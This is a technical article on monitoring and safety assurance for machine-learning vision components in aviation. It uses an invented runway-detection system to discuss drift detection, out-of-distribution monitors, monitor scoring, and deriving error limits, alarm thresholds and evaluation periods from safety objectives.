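A half-degree camera tilt causes this problem in the runway system. The images look as if the aircraft were pointing slightly to one side, but the same pixels now correspond to a different runway position. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) propose testing for such changes before deployment. They build a simulator of how the data arise, then strengthen or weaken one relation in steps until the model's performance becomes unacceptable. In an experiment with survey data on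 mental health, this exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not show. The test's results depend on how well the simulator represents reality.

The order of tests can make the problem worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for a change in the data first, then testing for a loss of performance only if the data has changed. This saves labelling effort, but a tilted camera would never trigger the second test. Developers should check at least a few answers whether or not the inputs have changed.

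### Detecting unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector checks one input at a time. Dario and colleagues built a simple one from four properties of an image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). They fitted a distribution to each property in the training images. The detector rejects an image if any property falls in the extreme tail of its distribution, for instance the outermost 1 percent.

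They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen, and on copies with artificial fog or blur. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or marked it too inaccurately. The table, calculated from their results, shows that rejections predicted errors poorly.

| Test images | Network was wrong | Detector rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 percent | 19.1 percent |
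| Light fog | 24.2 percent | 40.0 percent |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 percent | 94.7 percent |
| Light frosted blur | 27.2 percent | 19.6 percent |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 percent | 19.4 percent |

In heavy fog, the detector rejected almost everything, although the network was still correct about 71 percent of the time. With medium frosted blur, the error rate nearly doubled but the rejection rate barely changed. The network was small and the accuracy standard strict, so the error rates are a poor guide to how a finished product would perform. The mismatch between rejections and errors is more informative, because it results from measuring image properties that have no fixed relation to the network's errors.

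More elaborate detectors use the network itself. The Mahalanobis method takes the internal features *e*(*x*) that the network computes for an image and measures their distance from the nearest class in the training data:

distance = min<sub>c</sub> (*e*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>c</sub>) Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*e*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

where *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the average of class *c* and Σ describes how the features vary together. Another method uses the highest probability that the network gives to any class, and rejects the image if this is low.

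Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both methods are fundamentally unsuitable, because unusual features and low confidence are not the same as unfamiliar data. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two had similar features. A classifier can also give a dog a high probability of being a cat, in which case the confidence method fails to flag it.

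*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports partly conflicting results. Its tests of 21 detectors on 56 models showed that detectors do more than identify difficult cases, since they could generally distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model got wrong. But results depended heavily on how developers had trained the model, and more accurate models did not always bring better detection. A detector's score on one model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another, even a more accurate one.

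A safety argument depends more on whether a detector finds wrong answers than on whether it finds unfamiliar data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, recommend judging monitors this way because unfamiliar data may be harmless and familiar data may cause errors. They would still test each monitor against every type of threat the safety analysis identifies, since a monitor that works in fog may fail when a sensor breaks.

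### Estimating errors from known conditions and confidence

If the mix of conditions has changed but the error rate in each condition has not, developers can estimate the new overall rate from old test results. Importance weighting gives each test result a weight according to how much more common its conditions are in service:

estimated error rate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *error*<sub>i</sub>, where *w*(*x*) = *p*<sub>service</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>test</sub>(*x*)

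and *error*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if test answer *i* was wrong and 0 otherwise. If the runway tests had 5 percent haze and service has 20 percent, each hazy result gets a weight of 4 and each clear one 0.84, which gives the familiar 4.8 errors per 10,000 approaches. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods of this type commonly assume that *P*(*Y*|*X*) is unchanged. They also need enough test errors. In 10,000 test approaches with 5 percent haze, the developers would expect only one error in haze, and most of the estimate would depend on it.

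Another approach uses the network's confidence. A network is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of its answers with 90 percent confidence are right:

*P*(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

The average confidence of a calibrated network is then an estimate of its accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first adjust the confidence scores with labelled data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust each class separately, because a single correction can suit the common classes and leave the rare ones wrong. Their tool, MOVAL, combines several adjusted confidence scores to estimate accuracy and other measures. They report that it gives better estimates than earlier methods under a range of shifts.

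Calibration is least reliable when the data have shifted, which is when developers need it most. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) explains that ordinary calibration methods assume the new data come from the same distribution as the data used for calibration. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds that a shift amplifies a model's own biases, which weakens any estimate based only on its outputs. It proposes combining the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measuring how often the first model agrees with the combined prediction. This helps only if the two models do not make the same mistakes.

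For the runway system, average confidence is also too imprecise to show that A2 holds. Even if it were wrong by only one percentage point, which would be a good result in many applications, that would be ten times the error rate A2 permits. It could still reveal a sudden collapse in performance.

Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement instead. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. Train the network so that its last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of one.
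2. Draw many sets of predictions from that range for familiar data. For each set, calculate the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the main prediction, and keep the largest share. Repeat this many times.
3. Do the same for a batch from service, and raise an alarm if its largest share exceeds, say, 90 percent of the values from step 2.

On the newer photographs, D3M detected the harmful shift in 74 percent of trials with 50 images, far more often than the classifier test. On the heart records, it averaged 69 percent, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs. A developer has only one deployed system and could easily get a run that detects the shift poorly. D3M also uses only the inputs, so it would miss a change in the correct answers if the inputs stayed the same.

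A small number of checked answers can correct such estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's average loss in service rises too far above its level in normal conditions, and sets out a test with a controlled false-alarm rate. Prediction-powered methods generally estimate the average error on all the data automatically, then add the average difference between actual and estimated errors in a random, labelled sample. This removes the estimate's systematic bias, but the labelled sample must be large enough to contain some errors.

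### Checking an answer against the shape of the runway

In some systems, engineers can check an answer against physical facts. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapt a technique that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Their network marks the four corners of a runway and estimates the uncertainty of each. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the corners best, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares the two sets:

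test statistic = Σ (*corrected difference* / *estimated uncertainty*)²

The corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation use six, which leaves two for checking. If the uncertainties are right, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.2 in 1 percent of normal cases. In a test on 1,261 images, Valentin and colleagues placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. The resulting statistics were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no real aircraft position was consistent with such a runway.

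The method assumes that errors at different corners are largely independent. If all four corner estimates shift together, they may fit a different aircraft position perfectly. The half-degree camera tilt would therefore pass the check, as could a taxiway with the same proportions as the runway. The runway developers could catch the tilt by comparing the calculated orientation with the aircraft's instruments, but they would need another check for the taxiway.

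### Scoring a monitor

A monitor that rejects every answer prevents every error and is useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three scores that measure both effects. In the simplest version, for *n* images:

- safety gain = wrong answers rejected / *n*
- residual hazard = wrong answers accepted / *n*
- availability cost = right answers rejected / *n*

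Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate without a monitor. Dario and colleagues applied these scores to their boundary check, their out-of-distribution detector and a third monitor that examines values inside the network. For the third, they collected these values for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values lie outside every box.

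| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD boundary check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 40.8 percent of all images to do so. Rejecting that share at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, not much less than the monitors' 0.097. The network was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 percent of all images. On these unaltered images, the out-of-distribution detector alone did barely better than chance, while the monitor inside the network caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for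 safety-critical use.

Scores for single images can also mislead about the whole system. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped in front of a car. Image by image, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors with an availability cost of only 0.065. Over whole drives, it prevented only half the accidents, and the availability cost was 0.80 because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site. Rejecting a safe site sometimes left it with no good alternative, so a false alarm could reduce safety as well as availability.

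The runway display has the same problem. If a monitor wrongly rejects one image in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt the display at least once on 45 percent of approaches with 600 images. The developers should therefore score the monitor on whole approaches and decide beforehand how long an interruption has to last to count.

### Haze and switching off in the runway system

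Airport weather reports are enough to count the approaches in haze, so A1 needs none of the elaborate methods. A general shift test would be less useful. Suppose they apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to visibility each month, with about 1,670 approaches in service and 10,000 in the reference data. If the share of approaches in haze rose from 5 to 20 percent, the gap between the two cumulative distributions would be at least 0.15, well above the 0.036 that counts as significant at the 5 percent level. But the test would also raise an alarm if visibility fell from 30 to 20 kilometres on about 4 percent of approaches, a change that doesn't affect the component.

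The images can still be used to check the weather reports. If many images have low contrast despite reports of clear air, the airport may have missed some haze. Experts could look at a sample of the images to rule out a dirty lens.

The three scores show the tradeoff in blanking the display in haze. At 20 percent haze, a perfect haze detector would blank it on 4,000 approaches a year and prevent 8 expected wrong positions. The safety gain would be 0.0004, the residual hazard 0.00008 and the availability cost about 0.2. Crews would lose correct guidance on about 500 approaches for each wrong position prevented. This might be acceptable for a display that crews can do without, but the airline would probably want to know how much guidance it would lose before buying the system.

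For A6, the quality of the ground truth depends on why an approach leaves the ODD. Analysts can calculate nightfall at each airport precisely and check runway records for unmarked runways. Fog is harder because it can arrive between routine weather reports, so analysts cannot tell from them whether the display went blank within the required ten seconds. Some airports have instruments beside the runway that measure visibility continuously. Elsewhere, reviewers would have to judge from the images when the fog began.

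The developers also need to count false alarms. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 approaches leave the ODD each year, and the detector recognises 90 percent of them but also blanks the display on 2 percent of the others. It would miss 20 approaches, blank the display correctly on 180, and blank it wrongly on 396, more than twice as many. If crews came to see blank displays as a nuisance, they might take the display's warnings less seriously.

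A position can be correct even outside the ODD, so A6 and the error rate need separate scores. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors for an image classifier. The one built on a separate network was better at finding images with altered brightness, but it also rejected about twice as many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. It would therefore score better on A6 but worse on availability. The runway developers should count every approach on which the display stays on outside the ODD as a failure of A6, because nobody has tested the component there and one correct position is little evidence that the next will be correct.

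## Setting target values and thresholds

A metric needs a limit, a target value and a threshold before anyone can act on it. The limit is the worst value at which the system still meets its safety objective. The target value is what the metric should be if the system performs as designed, and the threshold is the observed value at which somebody must take a specified action. Developers calculate the limit from the safety objective. They have more freedom in choosing the target, which must leave a margin for what the tests could not reveal, and the threshold, which must give timely alarms without too many false ones.

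### From the safety objective to A2

Suppose the safety objective of the invented runway system is at most 2 undetected wrong positions per 100,000 approaches. "Undetected" means that neither the crew nor the separate check catches the error, and A3 assumes that this happens to 1 in 100 wrong positions. The limit for the component follows by division:

limit = objective / share that escapes = 0.00002 / 0.01 = 0.002

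The limit is 2 wrong positions per 1,000 approaches. The developers divide this by a margin factor of 2 to get the target in A2, 1 per 1,000. For 20,000 approaches a year, the limit is 40 wrong positions and the target is 20, while the number expected from the tests is 3.9.

The limit moves a long way if A3 is wrong.

| Wrong positions that escape (invented) | Limit per 1,000 approaches | Target per 1,000 approaches | Undetected errors per 100,000 approaches if the component makes 1 error per 1,000 |
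|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |

If 1 in 20 errors escapes detection, a component that exactly meets its original target produces two and a half times as many undetected errors as the objective allows. A2 would still be true, and the model would be unchanged since it passed its tests.

The margin is enough for the system to meet its objective if the component makes twice as many errors as planned, or if twice the planned share of errors goes undetected, but not if both happen. At 20 percent haze, for example, the component makes 0.48 errors per 1,000 approaches. If 1 in 100 of those errors goes undetected, there are about 0.5 undetected errors per 100,000 approaches, which is within the objective. If 1 in 20 goes undetected, there are 2.4, which exceeds it.

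A3 also combines two safeguards. Suppose the separate check catches half of all wrong positions, about the share that three monitors together caught in the experiment by Dario and colleagues. The crew must then catch 98 of every 100 that remain. Those may be harder to notice, so the crew's catch rate in simulator sessions with all kinds of errors could be too optimistic.

### Nine steps from failure modes to requirements

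The runway calculation starts with an error rate per approach, but developers first have to obtain such a rate from a model's test scores. EASA gives an example of how to do this under Objective SA-01, which covers the initial safety assessment. It has nine steps:

1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and the processing that ordinary software does before and after it.
2. List the ways in which the ML component can fail.
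3. Choose metrics for the model's performance and make an early estimate of the thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
4. Work out how these metrics translate into a probability for each failure mode.
5. Where possible, calculate how much worse the model could perform on new data, and add a margin to the metrics.
6. Convert the metrics into failure probabilities again, this time with the margin.
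7. Analyse how the later processing changes these probabilities.
8. Study the cases with unusually large errors, and find remedies for them.
9. Derive the safety requirements.

In the invented system, the model takes a cropped image and returns four corners. It can fail by returning no corners, by putting them in the wrong place, or by repeating the corners from an earlier image. A2 covers the second failure mode. Testing might measure it as the share of images with a corner more than a stated distance from its true position. But the safety objective is defined in terms of approaches, so step 4 needs a rule for how many such images make an approach count as wrong.

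Step 7 usually helps the developer, because later processing tends to remove some errors. EASA's landing example, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean, filters the aircraft's estimated position over time, which stops error probabilities from building up from image to image. The requirements for the system's model concern the distribution of errors over sequences of images. Filtering helps less with an error that stays the same for the whole approach, such as one from a tilted camera.

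Developers may have to return to the start after step 5 or step 8. If the margin in step 5 is too large to be practical, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's architecture. In step 8, the runway developers would find that errors are concentrated in haze, and could then exclude haze from the ODD or add a second sensor.

Most of the steps go from measured performance to failure probabilities. The safety objective first appears in step 3, and the example doesn't show how to calculate the early thresholds from it.

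### The generalisation gap and its averages

The margin in step 5 has to cover the generalisation gap, the difference between the in-sample error *E*<sub>in</sub> on the developers' own data and the out-of-sample error *E*<sub>out</sub> in operation:

*G* = |*E*<sub>out</sub> − *E*<sub>in</sub>|

Nobody can measure *E*<sub>out</sub> in advance, so developers look for a bound of the form *P*(*G* < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*. Here *ε* is the largest gap they will tolerate, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails because the data happened to be unrepresentative.

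One type of bound depends on the complexity of the model. EASA quotes a classic example:

*G* < √[(*d* × ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how varied a set of patterns the type of model can fit. For an invented network with a *d* of 10,000, a million independent images and a *δ* of 0.001, the bound is 0.23. A guarantee that the error rate will rise by less than 23 percentage points is no use to developers whose limit is 0.2 percent. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, developers can obtain bounds from test results, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large separate test set.

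In *MLEAP*, a 2024 research project for EASA, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues tried several kinds of bound on aviation tasks. They obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. Since camera systems usually rely on deep networks, the runway developers should expect to depend on test data.

EASA points out that even a tight bound holds only "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs". "Almost all" means that, with probability *δ*, the developers can be misled by an unlucky dataset. "On average" is the more serious qualification, because the error rate can be higher under some conditions. The runway component's average error rate is a fifth of its target, but its rate in haze is exactly at the limit of 2 per 1,000.

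Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, addresses this with two caps on the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set safety threshold. The global cap covers the whole test set, after subtracting the generalisation margin. A local cap, one and a half times as high, covers each group of conditions in which the model performs poorly. If a group exceeds the local cap, the developers must remove those conditions from the ODD or return to development. With the same ratio, the runway system's local cap would be 1.5 errors per 1,000 approaches, and its error rate in haze would exceed that.

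Dalla Corte justifies the looser local cap on the grounds that the system spends little time in difficult conditions. That is itself a design assumption, and it no longer holds when the hypothetical airline opens routes to hazy cities.

### An emergency braking system

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a target for a neural network from a safety objective. The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A network detects No Entry signs in camera images, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. The study considers only the alert, not the automatic braking. Because the pilots also watch for signs, a faulty alert counts as a minor failure, with an objective of 1 per 1,000 flight hours.

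An earlier safety assessment of the system allowed the ML component 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights. The assessment assumed an average of two signs per flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 misses per 10,000 signs.

Pai then simplifies the component's behaviour. The network examines 12 images and either finds the sign or misses it in each one. Ordinary software confirms the sign if the network found it in at least 6, so the component fails if there are 7 or more misses. If each image has the same miss probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is:

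*P*(failure) = Σ<sub>*i* = 7 to 12</sub> C(12, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup>

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result equals 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124, so that is the limit. Pai sets the target at 0.1, which means that the network must find the sign in at least 90 percent of test images.

Under this formula, if the network misses one image in ten (*p* = 0.1), the component would miss only about 0.5 signs in 10,000. If *p* doubled to 0.2, the component would miss about 39 signs in 10,000, nearly 80 times as many. A small margin in the network's score therefore makes a large difference to safety, as would a small decline in its performance in service.

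To decide how much test data is needed, Pai takes half the distance between target and limit as the tolerance and allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bound fails:

*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²) = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400 independent samples

The same formula would be impractical for the runway system. Half the distance between its target and limit is 0.0005, so the developers would need about 15 million independent approaches, or 760 years of flights by the whole fleet. Pai notes that the formula is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution, and that other methods could require less data. A calculation designed for rare errors needs far fewer approaches. If testers found 20 errors in 20,000 independent approaches, they could practically rule out a true rate of 2 per 1,000, because a system with that rate would make 20 or fewer errors in less than one in 1,000 such tests.

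The weakest assumption in the derivation is that misses in different images are independent. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of 3 seconds and another 20 metres while braking. The system must detect the sign within 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. Glare that hides the sign in one image will therefore probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 images succeed or fail together, a miss probability of 0.1 per image means that the component misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the objective.

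Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula only defines the requirements and that developers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. This works because one of the requirements is the original objective of 2 missed signs in 10,000, which developers must test on whole encounters with a sign. The 90 percent figure is useful for designing the network, but meeting it would not be enough.

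The study also assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and firmly mounted, that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that the processing before the network does not distort them. All of these would belong in an assumption list, as would the average of two signs per flight. The number of missed signs per flight would double at airports where aircraft pass four signs. Pai also calls the current requirements too optimistic, because they do not yet cover false detections.

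### Limits for the other assumptions

The runway developers can now fill in the numbers that were missing for A4 and A6, and find limits for the rest.

| | Limit (invented) | Target (invented) | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, haze is rare | 9.5 percent of approaches | 5 percent | The objective, if crews catch fewer errors in haze |
| A2, positions are rarely wrong | 2 per 1,000 approaches | 1 per 1,000 | The objective and A3 |
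| A3, someone catches the errors | 2 in 100 escape | 1 in 100 | The objective and the target for A2 |
| A4, errors do not cluster | 2 per 1,000 at any airport | 1 per 1,000 | The objective, applied to each airport |
| A5, cameras stay aligned | One misaligned camera for a month | None out of tolerance | The number of errors that A2's limit allows |
| A6, the system switches off outside the ODD | 98 percent of such approaches | 99 percent | A separate allowance |

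The limit for A1 depends on how well crews catch errors in haze. If they catch 99 of 100 in all weather, the fleet could fly every approach in haze and just meet the objective. If they catch only 90 of 100 in haze, the rate of undetected errors at a haze share *h* is:

(1 − *h*) × 0.0001 × 0.01 + *h* × 0.002 × 0.1

The rate of undetected errors reaches 2 per 100,000 approaches when *h* is about 9.5 percent. Until the developers know how crews perform in haze, they should use the stricter limit. A threshold of 15 percent would allow the rate to reach 3.1 per 100,000 before anyone had to respond.

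For A4, the developers decide that the objective should hold at every airport. This gives a limit of 2 wrong positions per 1,000 approaches, about ten times the fleet average predicted from the tests.

The tolerable rate of violations of A5 is almost zero. If the fleet has 40 aircraft, each flies about 500 approaches a year. One aircraft with a badly tilted camera could show a wrong position on every approach and reach the whole fleet's limit of 40 wrong positions in a month. The developers should therefore act on the first camera they find out of tolerance.

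For A6, the developers need a pessimistic guess, because nobody has tested the component outside the ODD. Suppose that 200 approaches a year leave the ODD, that 1 in 10 positions there is wrong, and that 1 in 10 of those errors goes undetected. If the display stays on for 2 percent of these approaches, the fleet has 0.04 undetected errors a year, a tenth of what the objective allows inside the ODD. The developers accept these errors in addition to those the objective allows. If the detector recognised only 90 percent of approaches outside the ODD, the fleet would have 0.2 undetected errors a year, five times as many.

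### Warning and action thresholds

One threshold per metric is rarely enough, because engineers need to start investigating before there is reason to stop using the system. They must find out why a metric has moved when it crosses the warning threshold, and reduce the risk if it reaches the action threshold, for instance by restricting where crews may use the display.

For A2, the developers could set the warning threshold at 10 wrong positions in a year. That is half the target, so A2 may well be true when the warning comes. But based on the tests, the developers would expect 3.9 wrong positions a year, and 10 or more would then occur by chance in fewer than 1 percent of years, so something has probably changed. If haze rose to 20 percent, the warning would come in about half of all years.

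If the action threshold is too low, the airline restricts a system that is performing as designed, but if it is too high, a system that has reached its limit stays in use. The table gives the probability of each mistake for three possible thresholds, assuming that errors occur independently and that the developers count them over one year. The length of the counting period is a separate decision.

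| Act when a year's wrong positions reach | False alarm, if the true rate is at the target (20 a year) | Missed alarm, if the true rate is at the limit (40 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 30 | 2.2 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 35 | 0.1 percent | 19 percent |

Statistics can't determine which row is best, because that depends on how serious each mistake is and how often the system is likely to deteriorate. Suppose the rate is at the limit in one year out of ten and at the target in the others. If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, 30 has the lowest expected loss of the three. If it is 100 times as bad, 25 does. The developer may underestimate how bad a missed alarm is, since passengers bear most of that risk.

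An action threshold must also leave time to respond. Suppose the share of haze rises by one percentage point a month in autumn and the airline needs six weeks to restrict the display. If the developers set the action threshold for A1 at 8 percent, the restriction takes effect just as the share reaches the limit of 9.5 percent. A warning threshold of 6.5 percent would give them another six weeks to prepare.

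### Thresholds that do not come from risk

Copying an existing threshold is easier than deriving one from a safety objective, which takes effort and requires numbers that developers may not have.

Many companies base thresholds on past performance. A common rule raises an alarm when a count is three standard deviations above its usual average. For the runway system this gives 3.9 + 3 × √3.9, or about 10 errors a year, the same as the warning threshold above. The rule detects change well but isn't based on harm, so a much worse component with an average of 39 errors a year would get a threshold of about 58, well above the limit of 40. The threshold can also drift if the developers keep recalculating it. After a year with 9.6 errors on average, the rule would give 19, and engineers would come to regard the extra haze as normal.

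A related approach compares the new system with the one it replaces. EASA's general principle is that introducing AI should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. This is a reasonable way to choose the overall safety objective if a comparable system exists and has a good record. Developers would still have to work out what the objective means for each component.

Human performance is an appealing benchmark for tasks that people already do. Pai mentions research that sets reliability requirements for machine vision by altering images in ways that do not affect human vision, on the principle that the machine should handle those changes too. This approach suits a component that replaces a person, but the crew has to catch the runway display's errors. Finding the runway as reliably as a pilot does will not be good enough if the camera and the pilot have trouble in the same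 haze, because the crew will then miss many of the camera's errors.

Conventional round numbers are the hardest targets to justify. In Belkacem and colleagues' project, the target for a system that inspects aircraft for damage was 95 percent accuracy. They question what such a figure means and how the errors in the other 5 percent are distributed. For the runway system, with 20,000 approaches a year, 95 percent accuracy would mean 1,000 wrong positions a year, 25 times its limit.

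Dalla Corte's global caps are more carefully considered, but they are not calculated from risk either. They allow an exceedance rate of 10 percent for minor failures and 5 percent for major ones, before the generalisation margin. Dalla Corte calls these values ambitious but achievable and says that other safeguards must complement them. In the runway system, a 5 percent error rate would meet the objective only if no more than 1 wrong position in 2,500 escaped detection. When a cap is based on what networks can achieve, someone has to check that the rest of the system can catch enough of the remaining errors to meet the objective.

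The runway developers would do best to derive limits and action thresholds from risk and use past performance only for warnings.

### Whether a learned component has a failure probability

All these calculations assign a probability to a wrong answer, and many engineers doubt that this makes sense. A trained network that no longer changes always gives the same answer to the same image. Its errors are therefore more like design mistakes in ordinary software than failures of worn-out parts, and aviation engineers don't assign probabilities to software design mistakes.

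*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that neural networks break a central premise of safety assurance in aviation. It cites DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, under which testing is only part of verification because tests cannot show that errors are absent, and argues that this concern is particularly acute for learned components. It proposes examining the internals of a network that marks runway corners to separate the features that represent geometry from those that reflect incidental style. If engineers could show that the network relies on the shape of the runway and not on the colour of the grass, they would have a reason to trust it that error counts cannot provide.

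Pai replies that the randomness is in the inputs. Nobody knows which images the camera will see next, although some are more common than others. The failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

*P*(failure) = Σ *error*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)

where *error*(*x*) is 1 if the model gives a wrong answer to input *x* and 0 otherwise. Pai proves that for a model with two possible answers, this equals the generalisation error that machine-learning researchers already use. Without such a number, developers would have no way to include the network in a quantitative safety analysis.

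The formula is sound, but it contains *P*(*x*), so the failure probability depends on both the model and the conditions in which it operates. For the runway component, the probability more than doubles when haze rises from 5 to 20 percent. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, that any performance guarantee requires inputs that fit the distribution identified during development. Pai warns that drift can change the failure probability, and recommends considering how long the inputs are likely to remain stable. A failure probability for a learned component should therefore always be stated with the mix of conditions for which it holds.

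Whether testing can establish a failure rate also depends on how rare the failure must be. Developers can test a rate of 1 per 1,000 approaches directly. For catastrophic failures of large aircraft, the target is at most one per billion flight hours, and a fleet that flew a million hours a year would need a thousand years to accumulate that many. The sceptics are right that testing cannot establish a rate that low.

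Their objection also matters at modest rates when errors repeat. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway at one airport may do so on every approach there in similar light. The fleet average, even if correct, would then understate the risk to passengers on that route, so A4 sets a separate limit to protect them.

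## Choosing the evaluation period

An action threshold of 30 wrong positions means little unless the developers also say how long they will count. If the invented fleet takes ten years to reach 30, the runway component is doing very well, but if it takes a month, the display should be switched off. EASA's *Concept Paper* asks for an evaluation period for each metric but gives no method for choosing one.

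The period has to be long enough to gather evidence and short enough to limit harm. Suppose the component's error rate doubles from the A2 target of 1 wrong position per 1,000 approaches to the limit of 2 per 1,000. The fleet then has 20 extra wrong positions a year, or one every 18 days. If the developers will accept ten of them before the airline restricts the display, the evaluation period, the wait for ground truth and the airline's response must together fit within six months.

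### How many error-free approaches are enough

Suppose the fleet has had no wrong positions at all. If the true error rate is *p* and approaches are independent, the probability of *n* error-free approaches in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the number needed for 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is close to 3/*p*, so engineers call it the rule of three. The time needed depends on how often the fleet encounters the relevant situation.

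| Claim about the invented system | Uses without a failure | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 positions are wrong | 2,995 approaches | 55 days |
| The display stays on in fewer than 2 in 100 approaches outside the ODD | 149 such approaches | 9 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches have an undetected wrong position | 299,572 approaches | 15 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 wrong positions go uncaught | 299 wrong positions | 75 years |

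The developers can use the fleet to check A2 within two months, but measuring the result that passengers care about takes 15 years. To check A3, they would need to stage 299 errors in a simulator.

The tests predict 3.9 wrong positions a year, a fifth of the target, but a component with that error rate has only a 56 percent chance of completing the required 2,995 approaches without an error. If one error occurs, the developers need 4,744 approaches in total, with no second error, to reach the same confidence. They should decide how to handle errors before they start counting, because if they restarted the count after every error, even a component with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would eventually complete 2,995 approaches without one.

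### A month, a quarter or a year

Once errors do occur, the developers need to tell an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one. If a window has *m* expected errors and the errors are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k*:

*P*(*k*) = e<sup>−*m*</sup> *m*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

The fleet flies about 1,667 approaches a month, so *m* for a one-month window is 1.67 at the target and 3.33 at the limit. For a quarter the values are 5 and 10, and for a year they are 20 and 40. The table uses alarm levels with a false-alarm risk of about 3 percent per window. It assumes that the doubling begins at the start of a window and that analysts check the results only when a window closes.

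| Window | Alarm at | False alarm per window, at the target | Detection per window, at the limit | At least one false alarm in a year | Average time to detection | Extra wrong positions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 5 errors | 2.8 percent | 24 percent | 28 percent | 4.1 months | 7 |
| Quarter | 10 errors | 3.2 percent | 54 percent | 12 percent | 5.5 months | 9 |
| Year | 29 errors | 3.4 percent | 97 percent | 3.4 percent | 12.4 months | 21 |

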